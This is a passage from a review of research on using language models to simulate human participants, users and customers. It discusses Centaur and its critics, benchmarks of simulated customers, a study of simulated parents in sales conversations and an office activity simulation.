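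Scores also fell when the prompt named a particular group, by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and by 1.2 points for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

### When post-training helps

Post-training improved many SimBench scores. The large Qwen2.5 model scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after instruction training, yet the base model was the best predictor of individual choices in Psych-201.

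Instruction training helped more when people agreed more. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, scaled from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when people split evenly among the options. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction training improved predictions by up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 75–25 split on a yes-or-no question. At higher entropy, training made predictions worse.

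Pretraining penalises a base model heavily if it gives almost no probability to something people write, so the model learns to cover the full range of what people write. Post-training rewards the model for answers that people prefer, which can narrow that range. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, the model can earn the most reward by giving that answer every time.

Hu and colleagues estimated that instruction training raised scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed the task better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by narrowing the range of answers. By these estimates, the typical model's score rose overall.

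The method of collecting answers also helps to reconcile the two studies. For base models, SimBench used the probability the model gave each option as the next token. It had post-trained models write out percentages, such as 30% for one answer and 70% for the other, which worked much better for them than using their token probabilities. A post-trained model may therefore be better at describing how a group would answer than at answering as one of its members. This fits REFLEX's finding that models judged experiments better than they acted them out.

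### Whether an assistant should play a user

Kang (2026) argues in *User Simulation via Language Models* that much of the reported failure of simulated users comes from using an assistant to play them. A base model learns from text by hundreds of millions of people and can continue in any of their voices. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it not to be vague or erratic, but real users are often both. On this view, user simulation needs a different kind of model from the start.

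Kang gives each character a life story, which a base model writes in response to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". Software then matches the stories to the demographics of real survey respondents, and the base model answers survey questions as a continuation of a story. This method came closer to the distribution of answers in Pew surveys than earlier persona methods did, including for under-represented groups.

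Psych-201 supports the preference for base models, though its small effects suggest that changing the model would fix only part of the problem. Base models are also awkward to use because they continue text rather than follow instructions, and companies often don't release the base versions of their best models. Kang proposes having a base model write the user's messages while an assistant supervises it. That could make the conversations more coherent, but if the assistant chooses among the messages, it may reject the vague or abrupt ones that made the base model worth using.

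Developers could also post-train the model on what users wrote and did instead of on what a good assistant should say. For instance, a model trained on real parents' messages would learn from the times they wrote "Busy" and left. Researchers have trained models this way on survey answers and social media posts, but the most closely studied of these models learned from records of psychology experiments.

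### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur in *Nature* in 2025. They built it by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments on memory, learning, gambling and other subjects. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and adjusted only a small set of added ones. They trained the model to predict only what participants did, not the instructions or the results they saw.

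Centaur predicted the behavior of new participants better than both Llama and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Its developers also tested it on experiments that differed from its training data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tests in detail.

It used the two-step task, in which a player chooses between two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses between two aliens, who may have treasure, and the chance of treasure slowly changes. Suppose a player takes the first rocket, lands on the less likely planet and finds treasure. A player acting from habit will take the same rocket again because it led to treasure, while one who plans will switch to the other rocket, which usually flies to that planet. People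 use a mixture of the two strategies.

Centaur had seen the rocket version in training. The test replaced the rockets with magic carpets and kept the rules the same.

| Model | Average NLL on the magic-carpet version |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Psychologists' model of habit and planning | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 |
| Even guess | 0.69 |

The developers also let Centaur play on its own, without correcting it after each choice. Its simulated players ranged from pure habit to pure planning, in proportions similar to those of human players. This result is more impressive than the NLL scores because its mistakes could accumulate.

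Two further results suggested to the developers that Centaur captures something about cognition. People took longer to make choices for which Centaur's predictions were less certain, and the model's internal activity predicted brain scans better after training than before. The developers presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, though more cautiously in the published paper than in an earlier draft.

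Other tests give mixed evidence of how well Centaur's training generalizes. In Psych-201, Centaur improved on its base model by a $d$ of 0.28 on tasks it hadn't seen, which shows that post-training can make a model more human-like. The gain was about twice the typical loss from ordinary post-training. Centaur also beat Llama in seven of nine experiments in Lehmen and colleagues' study of programmers. On SimBench, however, it scored only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-trained version of the same Llama model. Centaur did better than that version where people disagreed, but worse where they mostly agreed.

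### Prediction without a mechanism

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition. Any serious theory of memory rules out certain patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, or people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it, so psychologists can't infer from its success which processes people use.

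The lack of limits also matters for simulating bounded rationality. If Centaur predicts forgetting, it does so because people in the data forgot, so researchers can't tighten a memory limit to test its effect.

Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur read written versions of the tasks, while people in the original experiments often saw pictures and had to respond quickly. They point out that Centaur's developers never gave the written versions to people. The human and simulated participants may agree partly because the written versions leave out what made the original tasks hard.

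Da Pelo and colleagues question the evidence from response times. Researchers calculate Centaur's uncertainty from the probability it gives each option. If those probabilities match how people choose, they will be most even on difficult choices, which also take people longer. Centaur's uncertainty then matches response times mostly because its probabilities match people's choices.

They also tried to show that ordinary models could match Centaur without special training. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4, received information about the rewards in the two-step task and scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But this information included the reward on the current trial, which a person learns only after choosing. Without it, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, only slightly better than an even guess. The experiment therefore doesn't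 show that ordinary models predict people as well as Centaur does.

### What Centaur-style models read

Some critics suspected that Centaur hardly uses information about the task and instead predicts people's choices from their earlier ones. If someone has pressed the left key nine times in a row, the left key is a good guess for the next press, whatever the experiment is about. Two studies from 2025, each covering four experiments, found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the person's earlier choices.

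Ignoring instructions would be a serious flaw in a simulation. If an experimenter tells people to lose as many points as possible, they will start choosing the worst option. A model that ignores this instruction will predict no change in their choices, and it might similarly miss the effect of a change in a company's refund policy.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur, then removed parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments. For a choice among $k$ options, they measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

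$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{full}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the model lost nothing, and 0 means that it did no better than guessing.

| What the model could read | Average $R$ in eight models |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with vague placeholders for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
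| Choices alone | −0.26 |

In the last two conditions, the models also had a minimal list of the possible responses. A placeholder might replace "84 points" with "some points". The collapse shows that the models use what participants saw and won, and don't just continue a pattern of key presses. The models had trained only on complete transcripts, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, which can make a model confidently wrong.

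Less reassuringly, removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage by only 16%. That may be reasonable, because the models can infer much of the task from the trials. But it doesn't show that they would respond correctly to new instructions, which is a separate test and closer to what a policy simulation requires.

Oh and Gobet also found that model size matters mainly for unfamiliar tasks. On new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur when the researchers let training adjust more of the smaller model. On 18 experiments outside the training data, larger models did clearly better. All fourteen models trained on human choices beat the best base model without that training on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. A small model trained this way may therefore be worse than a larger base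 model at predicting people's choices in a situation nobody has studied.

### One task or 160

In August 2026, Orr, Cranford and colleagues returned to Centaur with a thought experiment in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*. They imagine a demon that can perfectly describe any task, including the procedure an agent uses to carry it out. The demon would describe what Centaur does in any two of its 160 experiments the same way, as reading the start of a story about a participant and continuing it. Since only the story changes, they argue that Centaur isn't a general model of many mental abilities.

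This argument depends heavily on counting the procedure as part of the task. By that standard, a person who used one method to solve every problem would have solved only one problem. Still, the argument is right that Centaur predicts a participant's behavior without sharing the participant's motives or moods. It doesn't want the treasure or get bored after a hundred trials, and its predictions reflect boredom only if the people in its data were bored.

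Centaur can still help researchers who want an explanation. Oh and Gobet propose using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a theory has left to explain. Suppose a theory of gambling scores 0.60 on some experiment and Centaur scores 0.50, where lower is better. The theory is missing something, and researchers can look for it in the trials where the theory does much worse than Centaur. If most of those trials come just after a large loss, researchers can add a rule about losses and test it on new people.

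Centaur's developers have used it this way, revising a simple model of a task until it predicted almost as well as Centaur. Oh and Gobet also cite GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes theories of behaviour as short computer programs. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models written by psychologists, even though the language model had no training on human choices beyond the examples in its prompt. Parts of each program stand for specific features of behaviour, such as how quickly a person learns from a loss, so a researcher can change one and see the effect. These programs answer the complaint about mechanism better than a higher score for Centaur would, although a readable program can also fit the data for the wrong reasons.

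### One person across several tasks

Psych-101 and Psych-201 do not link a participant's records across experiments. A model trained on them can learn how people in general gamble and share money, but not whether cautious gamblers are also generous. That connection matters if researchers want a simulated person to have stable preferences.

*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, October 2026) reports data on 591 Americans who each did six of twelve tasks, with a bonus for good performance. The tasks covered learning from rewards, trade-offs such as risk against return, finding structure (for example, sorting objects into categories), and dealing with other people. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Psych-101, then trained it further to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

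To check whether the model used information about the individual, the researchers showed it earlier choices by the same person, earlier choices by a different person, or no earlier choices. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) for people who weren't in the training data.

| Earlier choices shown | Rewards | Trade-offs | Structure | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.889 | 0.804 | 1.125 |
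| A different person's | 0.798 | 0.858 | 0.786 | 1.119 |
| The same person's | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.780 | 1.065 |

The person's own choices improved the model's predictions most in every category. Compared with a stranger's choices, they raised the typical probability the model gave to what the person did by about 7% for trade-offs, 6% for dealings with other people, 2% for rewards and less than 1% for structure. People evidently carry some habits from one task to another, and a model can learn to recognise them.

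The gains are modest, perhaps partly because people behave differently in different tasks. A man who gambles for small bonuses may be careful with his savings, and a model could learn little about one from the other. Past behaviour still looks more useful here than demographic facts did in Psych-201, though the two studies used different measures. For the matchmaking service, a parent's response to an earlier offer would probably predict her decision better than her age would, especially if the new offer involves a similar trade-off.

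The advantage was smaller on tasks that were entirely absent from the training data. Cross-Centaur predicted nine of the twelve tasks better than the same Qwen3 model trained only on Psych-101 and three worse, mostly by small margins. In one task with two slot machines, its simulated players also differed less from one another than real people did in how much they lost by choosing the worse machine.

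## Simulated users compared with field records

Companies that sell or give support through AI agents often test them on simulated customers first. Real customers can leave at any point, unlike volunteers in a slot-machine experiment, who usually keep choosing until the task ends. Researchers can use records of real conversations, purchases and working days to check whether such simulations behave like people who are free to stop.

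### Customers with an assigned goal

Developers testing an agent that handles returns or rebooks flights need customers for it to talk to. Real people are slow and expensive, but a language model can play thousands of customers overnight, and developers can rerun the same customers on every new version of the agent. They also train agents with simulated customers, because a fixed set of old conversations can't show how a customer would respond when the agent tries something new.

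*τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and must follow the company's rules. GPT-4 plays the customer from instructions the agent can't see. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money. The agent succeeds if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and tells her how much each option would save, $54.04 and $41.64.

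Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and revised the instructions until each task had only one possible outcome. A program can then score the agent by comparing databases. But the instructions also determine what Mei wants before the conversation starts. She can't decide that returning a water bottle is too much trouble, or get annoyed and shop elsewhere. As Chen points out, a test with an assigned goal can't show whether simulated customers lose interest when real ones would.

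### Paid people in the same roles

Researchers have checked these simulations by paying people to follow the same instructions, though psychologists found long ago that role-players can differ from people in the real situation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language models in the same roles. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models, at up to 77.8%.

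The simulated customers were easier to serve. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode, couldn't identify the order when asked, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o, simulating the customer in the same task, explained everything in full sentences and needed three. The table shows how often certain features appeared in customers' messages.

| Customers' messages | People | GPT-4o |
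|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Suppose an agent succeeds with 90% of customers who give full details at the start and 50% of those who don't. If real customers are evenly split, it succeeds 70% of the time. If every simulated customer gives full details, its simulated score is 90%. The developers then improve the agent so that it succeeds with 70% of customers who don't give full details at the start. Its real success rate rises to 80%, but its simulated score stays at 90%, so the developers may discard a useful improvement.

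A success rate close to the human one wouldn't prove that a simulation is realistic, because a simulated customer who is too helpful in some ways and too confused in others could produce it by accident. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation gave the agent success rates below 63.6%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following complicated instructions.

Zhou and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional messages became rarer. The model's overall resemblance to people, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

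The benchmark's measure of success is rough. The role-players thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. The results therefore show that cooperative customers raise an agent's benchmark score, but they are weaker evidence of how satisfied real customers would be.

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks according to how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five trials with a simulated customer. They took three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, so the agent's simulated success averaged 50%. Its success with American participants averaged 45.2%, but the gap was larger on some groups of tasks. With participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer,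 and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated trials.

Chance probably explains some of the difference on the hardest tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so tasks chosen for five failures tend to be easier than they look. But chance can't easily explain why the conversations failed for different reasons. In samples of 45 failed conversations each, the researchers blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of failures with human customers and 40.0% of failures with simulated ones. A company that relied on the simulation might work on the agent's database skills when it should be helping the agent handle misunderstandings.

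The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A test with a single simulated customer would miss this difference.

Role-players can have more freedom than Mei Davis. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) paid 897 people to look for clothes with an AI recommender as if shopping for themselves. Some of their 4,146 conversations were with a helpful recommender and others were with a deliberately confusing one. The confusing recommender made people report more than twice as much frustration.

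The researchers then built simulated shoppers using only conversations with the helpful recommender, either by showing a model similar conversations or by training it on them. When these shoppers met the confusing recommender, they became more frustrated and accepted fewer suggestions. Their reactions were closer to people's than those of a model given only a prompt, even though the prompt told it to quit if it felt too annoyed. This is useful evidence because the shoppers were tested on a different recommender from the one in the conversations used to build them. But a trained classifier could tell simulated conversations from human ones with 99% accuracy, and the human shoppers weren't spending their own money.

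### Parents who could refuse to pay

Chen collected 2,790 conversations between parents and the matchmaking service's AI sales agent. The parents could spend real money or leave without buying, and 793 of the conversations included a verified payment. Chen cut each buyer's conversation at the payment so that later messages couldn't reveal the outcome.

The main test used 374 of these conversations, 193 with buyers and 181 with non-buyers. Claude wrote the parent's next message at up to three points in each conversation (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages), each time continuing from the real conversation up to that point.

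A language model acting as judge then assigned the real and simulated messages to one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $u$ the real next message and $\hat u$ the simulated one, and let $\Phi$ be the stage the judge assigns. Decision fidelity requires that

$$P(\Phi(\hat u,h)=s \mid h) = P(\Phi(u,h)=s \mid h)$$

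for every stage $s$. Chen also defines a stricter version, conditional decision fidelity, in which the two distributions must match separately among people who later bought and people who didn't.

To measure the error, Chen uses depth bias, the simulated stage minus the real one:

$$D(h) = \delta(\Phi(\hat u,h)) - \delta(\Phi(u,h)),$$

where $\delta$ turns a stage into its number. For example, one real parent wrote "No need", which the judge scored as resisting (0). The simulated parent wrote "Tell me about it", which it scored as engaging (2), so the depth bias was +2. If the other two points in that conversation had biases of 0 and +1, the conversation's average would be +1. The table gives the average over conversations.

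| Simulator | Non-buyers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 |
| Claude, told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

Among non-buyers, the judge classed 25.1% of the real messages as resisting, but only 13.5% of Claude's. It classed 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of Claude's as considering, and 4.3% of each as deciding. Claude didn't invent purchases, but it often showed interest where the real parent was pulling away, which Chen calls the disengagement deficit. DeepSeek, from a different developer, produced nearly the same result.

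The small bias for buyers overstates the simulation's accuracy, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Simulated buyers were too keen at the first two points (+0.20 and +0.28) and not keen enough at the last (−0.20), when many real buyers were about to pay.

The errors also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents' messages were at the considering stage, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. An agent trained on these simulated parents and rewarded for arousing interest would learn to pitch far too often.

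In the last version in the table, Chen told Claude that real parents may be uninterested, stall, change the subject or not answer. The average bias across the sample fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but Claude now resisted too much when playing buyers, and the difference between the groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the model learned to act uninterested but not which parents should be uninterested, and that a better prompt won't fix the problem.

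### How much of the gap is the simulator's fault

That conclusion is too strong, because a perfect simulator could show the same pattern. The simulator has only the history up to each message, whereas the parent also knows her budget and mood. Whether she eventually pays reveals some of this, but only afterwards.

Suppose 100 parents have had exactly the same conversation so far. Fifty now write "Busy" (stage 0) and never buy, and the other 50 ask the price (stage 3) and do buy. A perfect simulator would write each message half the time, for an average stage of 1.5. Its bias would be +1.5 for non-buyers and −1.5 for buyers, although it matched the whole group exactly. No simulator could satisfy conditional decision fidelity here without information about which parents will buy.

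A fairer test is the average bias over all the service's customers, 28% of whom bought. Weighting Chen's two groups by that share gives about +0.31 for the ordinary Claude simulator and +0.02 for the one told it may lose interest. Resistance, weighted the same way, is 22.5% in real parents and 13.5% in the ordinary simulation. Simulated parents therefore disengage less than real ones even when parents aren't sorted by outcome, but the instruction may have reduced this gap more than Chen allows.

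Chen may still be right that the simulator misses signs of who is about to leave. In the ordinary simulation, resistance was almost the same for future buyers (13.6%) and non-buyers (13.5%), while real buyers resisted much less than real non-buyers. Chen could test whether the histories contained such signs by having people, or a trained forecasting model, use them to predict which parents would resist next.

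The judge's labels are also in doubt because nobody checked them against human ones. Chen argues that the judge's errors cancel because it scores both messages after the same history. That works for errors caused by the history, but not for those caused by how a message is written. A mother who writes "Busy" at work may come back in the evening, and if the judge labels her short message as resistance, it will exaggerate the difference between her and a more talkative simulated parent. The judge also scored both "Thanks teacher", the polite goodbye, and the simulated parent's request for a discount as considering, so the depth bias for that pair was zero even though one parent was leaving and the other was haggling.

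When DeepSeek judged 150 of the conversations instead, the difference between non-buyers and buyers was slightly larger, at 0.35. A quirk of the original judge, such as a tendency to read Claude's messages favourably, therefore probably didn't cause the result. Both judges could still share a mistake, such as reading short messages as resistance.

The study also covers only one service in one country, where parents often refuse indirectly to be polite. Zhou's results with English-speaking role-players support the broader claim that simulated customers are too cooperative. Those results can't show whether the problem is worse in simulations of people who won't buy, because every role-player had a goal to pursue.

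Finally, the real histories show only how parents responded to what the sales agent actually said. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates programmers from their recorded sessions with coding agents, notes that a faithful simulation should leave out a programmer's objection to a change if the new agent never makes that change. Similarly, if a matchmaking service cuts its price, old complaints about the price may no longer apply.

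### How users write and when they stop

Conversations that people have with chatbots for their own purposes are another record of behavior in which no researcher assigned the goal. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used WildChat, a collection of a million such conversations. They gave nine open models, all now old, a person's first message and the chatbot's reply, and asked for the person's next message. They tried 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations and compared the models' messages with the real ones on 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style.

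The models matched the real messages poorly. Twelve human annotators who wrote replies for the same task did about as well as the models on vocabulary, meaning and style, and better on grammar. A stranger's next message is hard to guess, so a low match alone doesn't show that a model writes unlike a human.

The models' tendency to continue conversations is clearer evidence. They continued between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, about as often when the real person had stopped as when the person had gone on. The annotators predicted the endings better than chance, but all nine models scored below a coin toss. The score makes the models look worse than they are, because it doesn't count correct predictions that a conversation will continue.

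The models most closely matched people who wrote somewhat like a chatbot, in long, polite messages with few typos. Ivey and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version that models simulate only a narrow range of human dialogue. A company that tested its support agent on simulated users like these would learn little about how the agent handles a short, angry message full of mistakes.

Models trained on the user's side of conversations simulate users better. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that one such model, UserLM-2.0, came closest to real users in revealing its requests gradually, but still used far more words per request than they did. *UXBench Pro* (2026) uses 150 real conversations to test simulated users, which must decide after each turn whether to stop. It scores the content, style and feedback of their messages separately, because a simulated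 user can sound like the real one without acting like them.

### A week in an office

Conversations cover only a small part of what people do. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 11 cameras to record a shared office for 43 hours over one working week. They labelled people's activities as using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone or being out of the room. They then simulated the five people who were in the office most, for about seven hours a day over about four days.

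The simulated workers moved around a virtual copy of the office, with memories and plans much like those in *Generative Agents*. Cheng and colleagues used three language models and tried six methods of making each simulated worker resemble the real worker it was based on. In two of the six methods, software also used statistics from the person's recordings, such as how often a phone call followed computer work and what the person usually did at each time of day.

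The table compares the simulated days with the real ones. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon measure, applied to how people divided their time among the six activities. Day-to-day variation uses the same measure to compare one person's days with each other.

| Information about the person | Divergence from real use of time | Changes of activity per day | Day-to-day variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | 26.7 | 0.097 |
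| Name and pronouns | 0.21 | 13.7 | 0.058 |
| Description by the person | 0.24 | 15.9 | 0.043 |
| Description with habits taken from the recordings | 0.19 | 11.7 | 0.064 |
| Description and two real days as examples | 0.22 | 13.3 | 0.044 |
| Description and statistics | 0.010 | 64.7 | 0.018 |
| Description with habits, and statistics | 0.010 | 59.0 | 0.026 |

Describing a person in their own words did not clearly improve the simulation over giving a name and pronouns. When given statistics, the simulated workers divided their time almost exactly as real people did, but they changed activity more than twice as often and their days were too similar to one another. An office manager could use these simulations to estimate how many hours people spend at their desks, but not how often they get interrupted.

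The close match on time is also weak evidence that the model decides as these people do, because the statistics came from the same days the researchers used for scoring. In the version that added only statistics to the description, the statistics also replaced the language model's own choice of what to do next.

Errors looked smaller when the researchers pooled data from the five people, because mistakes about individuals partly cancelled out. The study covered only five people in one office, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

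The cameras also couldn't record why anyone did anything, so a simulation that matches the recordings may not predict how people would respond to a change in the office.
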